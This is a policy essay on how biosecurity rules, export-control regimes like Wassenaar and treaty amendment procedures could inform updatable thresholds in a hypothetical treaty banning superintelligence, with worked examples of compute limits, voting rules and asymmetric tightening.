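Anyone who knowingly holds or transfers a listed agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's *Possession by Restricted Persons*. The maximum is ten years for some people, such as fugitives and those convicted of serious crimes. A separate offence, also from 2001, covers any biological agent or toxin, listed or not, of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, and carries up to ten years. This test resembles the general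 purpose criterion for chemical weapons. The first offence covers a careless scientist with a listed agent and the second covers a terrorist with an unlisted one, but neither covers a careless scientist with an unlisted agent.

### What the list has cost and prevented

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure how much these laws hindered research. It compares research on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. The averages below are as Morse reports them, and the last column is calculated by division.

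| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the control shows what would have happened anyway, the extra fall was by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. The select agent rules may not have caused all of it. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research being done, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and animal experiments under high containment. Funding also rose after the 2001 attacks, and a sudden increase in money may well lead a field to produce fewer papers per dollar for a while. With only two agents and one control, it is hard to separate these explanations.

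Dias and colleagues found that the field produced more papers each year and involved more organisations, although authors left it faster than in the control group. Researchers interviewed for the study complained mostly about paperwork. Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that researchers had to record precise volumes even when moving droppers of virus from one container to another. An Army virologist told him that the time needed to get clearance to enter a containment laboratory had risen from about a month in 1998 to between six and nine months. Even so, 93.4% of investigators in a survey Morse cited agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

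The benefits are harder to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of loss or release between 2004 and 2010, none involving theft, and investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments. This is reassuring, but there are no comparable figures from before the rules, and Morse worked at the CDC, which helps enforce them. The critics he cites note that a trained person could isolate many of the listed agents from nature, so locking up laboratory samples gives limited protection. Restricting an AI model that anyone can already download would have the same problem.

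Until 2010, every listed agent had the same controls, which made work on the milder ones needlessly difficult. President Obama then ordered the departments to identify the most dangerous agents, and a federal panel chose 13 for extra security, including three physical barriers against intruders. An AI annex could similarly grade its entries, with strict custody for the most capable models and simple registration for the rest.

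### From listed agents to any agent

The select agent list mainly addresses the risk of possessing a dangerous pathogen. To address the risk of making one more dangerous, the government developed rules on dual use research of concern (DURC), meaning legitimate research whose results somebody could directly misapply to cause serious harm. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for such research in the work they funded, and a 2014 policy gave duties to the institutions doing it. Both policies covered a project only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could also produce one of seven listed effects, such as helping the agent to spread or to resist a vaccine. Making an unlisted pathogen more contagious therefore fell outside both policies, though separate guidance from 2017 dealt with potential pandemic pathogens.

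Lists of activities often depend on lists of things. *Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of the Dangerous Activities Categories* (2019) includes one activity that applies to any agent, expanding the range of hosts it can infect, but another is making a "listed agent" resistant to antibiotics or vaccines.

A 2024 government policy combined DURC with research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), which are pathogens that an experiment has made more likely to cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline. A geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the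 National Institutes of Health (NIH) told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Meanwhile, the order had suspended federal funding for the research. The delay came entirely from the executive, since the change didn't need a vote in Congress.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents. It bars federal funding for research on any biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

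- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Research that only might lead to one of these can still get money after a review by independent experts.

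The policy describes this as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach, though the seven outcomes are also a list. They closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, and *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) traces most of them to a 2004 report. Officials have repeatedly changed the list of organisms over the same period. Descriptions of harm seem to last much longer than descriptions of what could cause it. In an AI annex, "training a system to copy itself" might still make sense long after a FLOP figure had become useless.

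### The price of a broader rule

A scientist can tell in a minute whether an organism is on a list, but applying the 2026 policy requires judging what an experiment might do. A project has the "potential" for an outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", a standard that people can interpret differently. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must check all their proposed and ongoing work in the field, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026). In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) had already warned that the time such rules take up depends on every proposal reviewed, including those that turn out to be exempt. Their study relied on conversations with a limited number of people and did not measure that time.

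Wain-Hobson welcomes the case-by-case review because no set of lists can anticipate everything biologists might do. The infectious disease experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Both concerns apply to AI, where experiments are often quicker than animal studies and reviewers would have many more to assess. An activity list would make sense for large projects, with small ones left alone unless something unexpected happens.

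The select agent regulations are law and bind everyone, whereas the DURC policies and their successor are conditions of federal funding. An institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the 2026 policy, which states that stopping all such research would require legislation. A researcher who breaks the policy can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. That is a serious threat to a university laboratory but would hardly affect an AI company that relies on private investors, so a ban on superintelligence would need statutory force from the start.

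The 2026 policy was still taking effect late in the year. Its independent review body was due by 18 October and its guidance by 17 November for institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. Research done purely on a computer, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy calls for officials to monitor the use of AI in biology but does not ban it.

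### Could a genetic sequence settle the matter?

The 2010 US National Research Council report *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* concluded that scientists could not reliably predict from a genetic sequence alone whether an unfamiliar organism would be dangerous, and that this was unlikely to change soon. If scientists could make such predictions, officials would not have to choose between listing organisms and judging experiments. Scientists can, however, compare a sample's sequence with those of known members of a listed species and its closest unlisted relatives to help determine whether the sample belongs to that species.

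The current list already uses genetic sequences to a limited extent. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, it covers synthetic genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but only whole genomes, so it leaves out shorter dangerous sequences.

An AI model's weights present a similar difficulty. An inspector may be able to show that one file of weights is a copy or close descendant of another, which is useful if the annex names particular forbidden models. But nobody can yet reliably work out everything an unfamiliar model can do by inspecting its weights, so someone still has to run and test it.

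### When nobody meant to create the danger

Suppose a team with a federal grant is working on a vaccine against a poultry virus that isn't on any list. To get a better yield, the team grows the virus in mammal cells for many generations. Ferrets in the same building fall ill, and the virus turns out to spread between them through the air. Without intending to, the team has made the virus more transmissible and changed its host range.

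Under the select agent rules, the team can keep the virus unless officials add it to the list. The offence based on purpose does not apply because vaccine research is peaceful, and the 2012 policy would not have applied because the virus was not one of the 15 agents. The 2026 policy does apply if an outbreak could do serious harm, because the research has achieved a listed outcome, regardless of what the team intended. The team must stop immediately and tell its institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If the team fails to recognise the outcome, it can lose its funding even though it acted in good faith. A private company with no federal money could continue the same experiment.

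Suppose an AI company trains a model to find and fix software faults, and six weeks later the model has become much better at breaking into networks. An annex that lists systems by test score would cover the model once its score passed the limit. An activity list that covers only training designed to improve hacking would not cover this training, although a rule on recklessness might. A rule worded like the 2026 policy would cover the company as soon as the improvement appeared, and would require it to stop and report.

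That rule would need two changes to work for AI. The vaccine team noticed sick ferrets, but the company will notice nothing unless it tests for hacking, so the rule would also have to require tests at fixed points during training. And since almost any training in programming makes a model slightly better at hacking, the duty to stop would need a numerical trigger. The invented statute sets its limit at 50 points, so the commission might set the trigger at 40, which would leave time to investigate before the model became dangerous. A company should not face prosecution if it stopped and reported at 40, but it should if it kept training, hid the result or skipped the test to avoid knowing.

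## Who must agree before an annex changes

Clause 3 of the invented statute gives one legislature 90 days to reject a new figure. If the same text became a treaty, dozens of governments would want a say in the annex, and the drafters would have to decide how many must agree to a change. One government's objection could keep an old threshold in place even if a commission measured training efficiency perfectly.

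### Consensus, majorities and silence

Under consensus, a change passes if no member formally objects, so unenthusiastic governments can let it through by staying silent. Any member can also block a rule it opposes, even if all the others want it. A qualified majority is a set share of the votes larger than half, often two thirds. Deciding this way is much faster when members disagree, but states may have to obey a rule they voted against.

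Treaties also differ in how a change comes to bind each state after the vote. An ordinary amendment usually binds only the states that ratify it, and many parliaments take years to do so. Under tacit acceptance, a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, switched to this method after its older amendment rules failed. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect because too few states formally accepted them.

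An opt-out lets a state that objects to a change stay in the treaty without applying it. No state has to accept a rule against its will or can block the change for the others, but the rules then differ from country to country.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members agree on common lists by consensus, and each member then requires export licences under its own law. The lists are politically but not legally binding, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that one member may even approve a sale that another has refused.

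Thirty-three states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. It now has 42 members, listed in its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They include the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, the UK and every EU country except Cyprus. China is not a member.

Experts work on proposals during the year, and the members normally adopt changes at a plenary meeting in Vienna around the start of December. The pandemic interrupted this cycle, and the 2022 plenary was the first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). Even without a pandemic, adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

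Consensus also makes mistakes slow to correct. In December 2013, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the members added an entry for "intrusion software", meaning software designed to defeat a computer's defences. They wanted to restrict the sale of hacking tools to repressive governments, but the entry also covered technical information that security researchers send one another across borders to fix flaws. The researchers protested. Although hardly anybody had wanted to stop people fixing software, the members took until December 2017 to agree on exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

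The damage was limited because the lists were not binding. The United States published a draft rule in 2015, shelved it after the protests, and did not add the corrected version to its regulations until 2021. A treaty that banned superintelligence would probably not let its members wait for a correction. If its annex accidentally outlawed harmless research, they would have to enforce the mistake until everyone agreed to remove it.

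### The arithmetic of 42 consents

If each of the 42 members independently agrees to a proposal with probability p, the chance of consensus is p⁴².

| Chance that each member agrees | Chance that all 42 agree |
|---|---|
| 99% | 66% |
| 98% | 43% |
| 95% | 12% |

Under consensus, a proposal that almost everyone likes can fail most of the time. A two-thirds rule would require only 28 votes. If each member had an 80% chance of agreeing, the proposal would pass about 99% of the time under the two-thirds rule, but less than once in ten thousand attempts under consensus.

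Real governments do not decide independently. They negotiate beforehand and revise a proposal until the doubters can accept it, so consensus is often easier to reach than the table suggests. It can also be much harder, because if one member is determined to object, the chance is zero however keen the other 41 are. A member may block a proposal it has no technical objection to, either to punish the others or to get something in return, and it will choose the proposals whose failure hurts them most. Strategic vetoes would therefore stop important changes and let trivial ones through, whereas independent objections would hold up both at about the same rate.

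### What Russia blocked

Something like that seems to have happened after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The members kept updating the lists, and in 2025 they revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and removed underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. But SIPRI reports that they could not agree on several additions "due to a Russian veto".

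The evidence for the veto is good but mostly indirect, because Wassenaar does not publish who objected to what. In January 2024 the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) stated that Russia "is reported" to have blocked important controls on emerging technologies, citing testimony to the US Senate and papers from think tanks. The Commission later made a related claim in its own name. The memorandum attached to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of list changes in 2024 to difficulties caused by Russia's behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a think tank's report because the Commission speaks for governments that took part in the meetings, but the memorandum does not name any blocked item.

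Those items were identified by people who were not part of the negotiations. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that a European Parliament research briefing described the quantum and semiconductor entries the EU added in 2025 as technologies Russia had blocked. That is very plausible, because many Wassenaar members adopted similar controls on their own soon afterwards.

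It is much less clear that all these entries would have passed without Russia's objections. CSIS notes that European governments were wary of controls that explicitly targeted China, and some might have objected to particular chip thresholds if Russia had not done so first. The pandemic backlog probably also contributed.

The other members could not solve the problem by removing Russia. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and CSIS points out that expulsion would itself need the agreement of all 42 members.

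### Controls outside the consensus

The Wassenaar lists are not binding, so members could go further on their own. In 2024 several adopted plurilateral controls, meaning that a group of willing states required licences to export the same items, without a decision by the whole body. France restricted exports of quantum computers and advanced semiconductors from February, followed by the UK in March and Canada in June. Italy, Spain, Japan, Norway and others tightened their own controls later that year.

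The United States made the arrangement more formal on 6 September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (2024) summary says the US rule covers several quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) items. Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) explains that exporters need a licence for these items worldwide, but that a new exception covers partner countries with equivalent controls of their own. By CSIS's count, eleven countries had already adopted or announced such controls, and the exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for each one.

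This design gives other governments a reason to join, because countries that copy the controls get easier trade with the United States, while those that don't have to wait for licences. Every member of Wassenaar has a veto, but under the American exception, officials in Washington judge whether another country's controls are equivalent to their own.

### How the EU got round the veto

The EU had a harder problem because its members share a single market. A company in a member state with no controls on quantum computers could buy one from a member state that controlled them, and then export it. The Commission updates the EU's common control list by delegated act, but it can legally add only items that the member states have committed to control under a treaty or as members of a regime such as Wassenaar. A Russian veto at Wassenaar therefore also blocked the same additions to the EU list.

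Several countries filled the gap with national lists. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and warns that these lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A member state can apply an item on another's list to its own exporters, but doesn't have to.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that on 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission they had all accepted extra commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as enough to use its power to amend the annex, although Wassenaar had not adopted the items. The new entries, known as the 500 series, took effect on 15 November 2025. Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls* reports that the UK adopted them the same month.

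The legal argument is clever but a little strained. The power covers commitments that states accept "as members" of a regime, and most lawyers would probably have read that as commitments the regime itself had agreed to. The drafters of a superintelligence treaty could avoid the question by stating what a group of members may do when the full body cannot agree.

The EU used the same route again in 2026. Its members accepted a second set of commitments on 15 April, and the resulting list took effect on 20 November, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The 2025 list covered chips with a score of at least 6,000 on a scale of peak computing power. The new one also covers data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000, if the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. For example, a data-centre chip that scores 4,000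 needs a licence if its area is 600 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.7, but this entry would not cover it at 700 square millimetres, where the density is 5.7.

The two updates took 176 and 219 days from the commitments to the day the list took effect. That is quick for 27 countries, but the count begins only after all of them had agreed. EU companies waited more than 21 months after France acted before uniform rules on the first set of items took effect.

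Changes that Wassenaar does agree on also reach EU law slowly. Its members announced the removal of underwater vision systems in early December 2025, and the EU list dropped them almost a year later, in November 2026. The Commission has experience updating the list. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts seven delegated acts between September 2021 and December 2025, six of which updated the list. The EU has never changed its AI threshold by delegated act, although the two procedures are similar.

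National lists also still exist. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published a new compilation of them in July 2026. Wassenaar is due to hold its next plenary in December 2026, and Russia is still a member.

### How other treaties change their annexes

Wassenaar's rules are unusually rigid. Several binding treaties change their technical lists by majority vote or by treating silence as consent, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, CITES (which restricts trade in endangered species), and SOLAS (the IMO's convention on safety at sea).

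| Procedure | Agreement needed | Time limits | Exit for a state that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XV, technical changes to annexes | The Executive Council recommends a change, which passes if no state objects. After an objection, the conference of members decides, by two thirds if consensus fails | Up to 90 days for the recommendation, 90 for objections and normally 180 before the change takes effect | Only withdrawal from the treaty |
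| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds, including majorities of both developing and developed countries | Six months' notice, then six months after official notification | Only withdrawal |
| CITES Appendices I and II | Two thirds of the states that vote for or against | 150 days' notice, then 90 days after the meeting | A reservation for the species, within 90 days |
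| SOLAS, most of the technical annex | Two thirds in committee; fails if more than a third of states object, or states with at least half of world merchant tonnage | Six months' notice, one or two years for objections, then six months | The objecting state is not bound |
| 1961 UN drug convention | Majority vote in the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs | Takes effect when each state receives notice; 90 days to request a review | None for the individual decision |
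| 1971 UN drug convention | Two thirds of the same commission's members | 180 days, during which a state can request a review | A partial opt-out for newly listed drugs |

The drug conventions go furthest in letting a few states decide for the rest. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs has 53 members, while more than 180 states have joined the 1961 convention. In December 2020 the commission removed cannabis from the convention's strictest schedule by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. The decision changed the treaty for every state that had joined it, though most of them had no vote.

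Russia belongs to both the Chemical Weapons Convention and Wassenaar, which makes their procedures useful to compare. When Russia objected to the Western proposal on Novichok agents, two thirds of the voting members at the full conference could have adopted it anyway. Russia was probably more willing to compromise because it knew it could only delay the proposal. The process still took about 20 months, from October 2018 to June 2020.

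Even a smooth procedure may be slow compared with AI progress. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of three each year, the lowest of the main estimates. An uncontested change could take 360 days under the chemical weapons timetable, so a commission would have to set its new limit at about a third of the compute currently needed. The SOLAS timetable takes at least two years from first notice, which would lower the limit to about a ninth of the current amount. CITES needs only 240 days, but its members usually meet about once every three years. If a proposal just missed a meeting, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 27 before the next one.

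These delays exist partly so that governments can change their own laws. A superintelligence treaty could shorten them by asking members to pass laws that refer to whichever version of the annex is in force, though some constitutions would make that difficult. It could also copy the 1961 drug convention, under which a decision takes effect for each government as soon as that government is notified.

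Opt-outs are a poor fit for a ban. When a country refuses to protect a species of whale, it harms that species, but other countries can keep their own protections in place. A country that keeps the old compute limit can train the very system that the new limit was meant to stop, and its competitors will be reluctant to hold back. The 1971 drug convention allows a milder opt-out, under which a state must still apply some minimum controls. For AI, such a state might still have to report its large training runs and admit inspectors. That would be better than nothing, but it would only let other states monitor the growing danger, not prevent it.

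### Would a coalition be enough?

Supporters of plurilateral lists can fairly claim that these lists kept controls adaptable. Russia's veto delayed the other members, but they then controlled the items anyway. A smaller group should also agree more easily. If each member independently agrees with a probability of 95%, all 27 EU countries agree 25% of the time, while all members of a group of seven agree 70% of the time. CSIS reports that some experts favour small groups, modelled on the G7, that would include the main technology producers.

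A small group's list can also shape controls in many countries outside the group. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's without being members, and SIPRI describes the regimes' lists as a primary reference for many other non-members. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, calls the lists a "public good" and says the organisation holds regular talks with 45 partner countries.

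An export control and a ban on superintelligence need different members. An export control stops others from getting something, so it can work well if the countries that make the thing join. A ban stops the participants themselves from building something, so it needs every country that could build it. China could build superintelligence, and it is not in Wassenaar. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, already exceeds the model treaty's training limit. A coalition that lowered its own limits every six months without China would have an up-to-date annex but no control over one of the two countries that matter most. If the United States also stayed out, the annex would bind almost none of the leading developers.

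Leaving states out may also make them harder to bring in later. SIPRI notes that a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution reflected many states' criticism of the export control regimes and of national controls. A government that sees chip controls as an attempt to hold it back will not readily trust a compute limit from the same group. But the American licence exception suggests that access to chips could be a reward for joining the ban. This might work on a country that depends on foreign chips, but would work less well on one that can make its own.

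So the objection is stronger than the argument for coalitions, at least for the ban itself. Coalitions can sensibly control the chips and chipmaking machines that their members sell, and update the lists of controlled items as often as they like. Limits on training require both the United States and China to join the same treaty, and neither is likely to join if the other members can easily outvote it. The SOLAS rule offers a possible compromise because it counts ships as well as states. Under a similar rule for AI, a new limit would fail if the objecting countries had more than half of the world's AI computing power. The United States probably has that much on its own, so it would have a veto, while China would need allies to block a limit. The drafters could lower the share until both countries had a veto, but that would recreate the problem Wassenaar has with Russia, although only two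 governments could cause it.

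## Rules that make tightening easier than relaxing

An asymmetric amendment rule treats stricter and laxer limits differently, usually by making an annex easier to tighten than to relax. Most treaties require the same share of votes for either change.

Lowering the invented statute's compute threshold from 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁶ would tighten the ban by covering more training runs, and so would lowering the test score threshold from 50 to 40. Other changes could tighten the ban for some companies and relax it for others. Suppose the commission halves the compute threshold but stops counting the computation used to generate synthetic data. Most companies would face a stricter limit, but one that relied heavily on synthetic data might face a looser one. The safest definition is that a change counts as a tightening only if everything that was unlawful before remains unlawful.

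The rules for tightening and relaxing can differ in the votes they require, the evidence they require, or how long the change lasts. A commission of eleven could need six votes to tighten its annex and eight to relax it. It could tighten on a reasonable suspicion of danger but relax only on good evidence of safety. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would work roughly this way, with a ban now and strict conditions for lifting it. The commission could also tighten quickly for a year, after which the old figure would return unless the commission completed its full procedure. A relaxation would have to go through the full procedure before taking effect, and would then be permanent.

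### The argument from irreversible harm

Arrow and Fisher (1974) made the classic economic argument for this kind of caution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered decisions such as whether to build on wild land before anyone knows how much people will later value the land.

Applied to the annex, the argument assumes that a compute figure set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. The commission can raise a low figure next year, after companies have lost a year, but if the figure is too high and somebody builds a system that defeats the authorities, there may be no commission left to lower it. The argument also assumes that the commission will know more next year and can still act on what it learns. If all this is true, waiting to raise the figure has value even for a commission that is not risk-averse.

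Suppose that relaxing a limit brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years, but there is a 2% chance that it also causes a disaster costing 90. Relaxing now is worth

2 − 0.02 × 90 = 0.2,

so it looks worthwhile. But if a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the danger is real, the commission can give up the first year's benefit and relax only if the tests find nothing. That is worth 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, nearly five times as much.

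The result depends heavily on how well the tests detect danger. If they detect a real danger only half the time, there is a 1% chance that the commission relaxes the limit despite a real danger, and waiting is worth 0.98 − 0.01 × 89 = 0.09. Relaxing at once would then be slightly better. Anyone who uses irreversibility to justify a long restriction should therefore be able to explain what the commission expects to learn in that time.

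A needless restriction can also be only partly undone. Some patients could die while a useful medical system is on hold, and a research team that has broken up may never re-form. But these losses are limited in a way that the loss of human control over AI may not be.

### How likely must the danger be?

Let p be the probability that permitting something leads to catastrophe. Let c be the cost of restricting it needlessly, and L the net loss from missing a real danger, after subtracting whatever the restriction would have cost. Restricting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c, because the restriction is needless only if there was no danger. Permitting has an expected loss of p × L. The commission should therefore restrict when

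p > c ÷ (c + L).

If c is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1%, so a commission could be 98% sure that a system was safe and still be right to forbid it.

However, nobody knows L, and reasonable people's estimates may range from a serious but temporary breakdown of public services to the death of everyone alive and the loss of all later generations.

| Net loss from a missed danger (with c = 1) | Restrict if the probability is above |
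|---|---|
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% |

Two commissioners who agree that the probability is 0.5% will vote differently if one puts L at 99 and the other at 999, and no experiment will settle their disagreement. Averaging doesn't help much. If L is equally likely to be 9 or 9,999, the average is about 5,000 and the threshold falls to 0.02%, so the higher estimate almost entirely determines the result. If L has no upper limit, any probability above zero justifies a restriction, and the commission could never relax anything.

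It makes sense for experts to estimate p and for the legislature to decide how much needless restriction the public should accept to avoid a disaster, because that is a political judgement. A legislature that writes an asymmetric rule makes a rough version of that judgement in advance, without having to agree on a number for L.

The formula also gives some support to temporary tightening, because weak evidence can justify a short restriction without justifying a long one. Suppose a needless one-year restriction does 1 unit of harm, a needless permanent one does 20, and a year is long enough to find out whether the danger is real. With L at 99, the commission should impose the one-year restriction at any probability above 1%, but the permanent one only above 20 ÷ 119, or about 17%.

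### Air conditioners that may not get worse

In 1987, the US Congress set minimum efficiency standards for household appliances and told the Department of Energy to review them by fixed dates. The department may keep or raise a standard but may not lower it. Lawyers call this extreme form of asymmetry an anti-backsliding rule.

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham*, a 2004 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, shows how an agency can try to escape such a rule. On 22 January 2001, two days after a change of president, the government's official journal published a new efficiency standard for central air conditioners. It raised the minimum from 10 to 13 on the SEER scale, which measures cooling per unit of electricity, and gave manufacturers until 2006 to comply. The new administration postponed the standard's formal effective date, then suspended it indefinitely,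 both times without asking for public comment. In May 2002 the Department of Energy replaced the 13 with a 12, which would let a unit use about 8% more electricity for the same cooling.

The department argued that the ban on weakening a standard did not apply until the effective date had passed and the department had finished any reconsideration. It controlled both events, so it could have postponed the ban indefinitely. The court held that the ban applied from publication and struck down the weaker standard.

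Under clause 3 of the invented statute, a new figure takes effect 90 days after publication. The protection against relaxing should begin on publication. If it began only when the figure took effect, an AI commission could publish a lower figure, come under pressure from companies, and withdraw it on day 89 by an ordinary vote.

A rule that forbids all relaxation preserves mistakes as well as good decisions. The head of the air-conditioning industry's trade association complained to the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the judges had decided the case on process rather than on the rule's effect on millions of people. He had a point, because once the court found that the law forbade a reduction, it did not have to decide whether 12 was the better standard.

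The anti-backsliding rule may also make regulators slower to act. Congress required the department to decide on air conditioner standards by January 1994, but the department published its decision seven years late. Congress caused part of the delay with a moratorium in 1995, and the court did not blame the anti-backsliding rule. Still, officials have a reason to hesitate before tightening a standard they cannot later relax.

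The Montreal Protocol has become much stricter even though its members can tighten or relax the reduction schedules for listed chemicals by the same vote. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 the members changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Industry was developing substitutes, which made each tightening easier to accept. A symmetric rule can therefore work well when compliance is getting cheaper.

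That might be true of a compute limit, up to a point. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for harmless models as well as dangerous ones. If the commission lowers the limit at the same rate, developers can keep building roughly what they could build before. But a developer who wants a more capable system every year will still find the limit increasingly restrictive.

### Cannabis and lists that only grow

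American drug law has an emergency procedure for adding a drug to the schedules but no equivalent for removing one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), placing a drug in a schedule normally requires formal rulemaking and an assessment of eight factors, including the drug's effects and its risks to public health. But the attorney general can list a drug temporarily, with less fact-finding, when this is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The temporary listing lasts two years and can be extended by up to one year while the ordinary process is under way.

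Critics of asymmetric rules fear that lists of restrictions only grow. An official who relaxes a limit is blamed if something goes wrong, while hardly anyone notices the research that a needless limit prevented. Temporary measures also tend to last, as did the emergency ban on fentanyl-related substances, which is now permanent.

Cannabis, for example, had been in the strictest schedule of the 1961 UN drug convention, alongside heroin, for 59 years (UN News, *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*). The World Health Organization (WHO) began its scientific review on 2 December 2016 (*CND monitor*, 2022), and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs removed cannabis from that schedule on 2 December 2020, by 27 votes to 25. If one country had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. If relaxing a control had required two thirds of the votes cast for or against, the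 change would have needed 35 votes and failed by eight.

Even this narrow victory changed little. UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020) explains that the commission followed only this one of the WHO's eight recommendations. Cannabis stayed in another of the convention's schedules and under all the convention's levels of control.

The United States voted for the change, according to the roll call in the Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV* (2020). Under its own law, it had kept marijuana in Schedule I, the strictest class, since 1970. In August 2023 the US health department recommended moving it to Schedule III, which allows medical use, and the Justice Department proposed this in May 2024. The hearing process began in August 2024 and stopped in January 2025 after the judge retired. The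 government later withdrew that process and started again, according to Mondaq's *Cannabis Rescheduling* (2026).

On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department bypassed the ordinary procedure and moved marijuana covered by a state medical licence, and any approved medicines made from the plant, to Schedule III. It relied on a power to schedule drugs as international treaties require, which lets the attorney general skip the usual findings and hearings. Mondaq's *Relief, Finally?* (2026) notes that the DEA also considered itself free of the general duty to invite public comment. The government thus used a provision for carrying out treaties that restrict drugs to loosen a restriction. When the official way to relax a rule is very slow, governments look for another, which may have fewer safeguards.

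Opponents have asked a federal appeals court to reverse the order, Reisman (2026) reported on 25 November in *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed*. Under the schedule both sides proposed, the last briefs are due in February 2027, according to Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026).

All other marijuana remains in Schedule I. The new hearing on rescheduling the whole drug ran from 29 June to 15 July and produced more than 2,500 pages of testimony. The two sides then argued over a GAO report that had found gaps in how the government evaluates drugs. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported on 6 November that the judge had yet to decide. By then, more than three years had passed since the health department's recommendation. The DEA had taken about as long to ban 17 relatives of fentanyl one by one.

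The comparison isn't quite fair, because people disagree far more about the harms of cannabis than about those of fentanyl. Some of the delay reflects that disagreement, and a symmetric procedure would probably have been slow too. The UN rule is symmetric, since the same majority can add or remove a drug, and removal still took decades.

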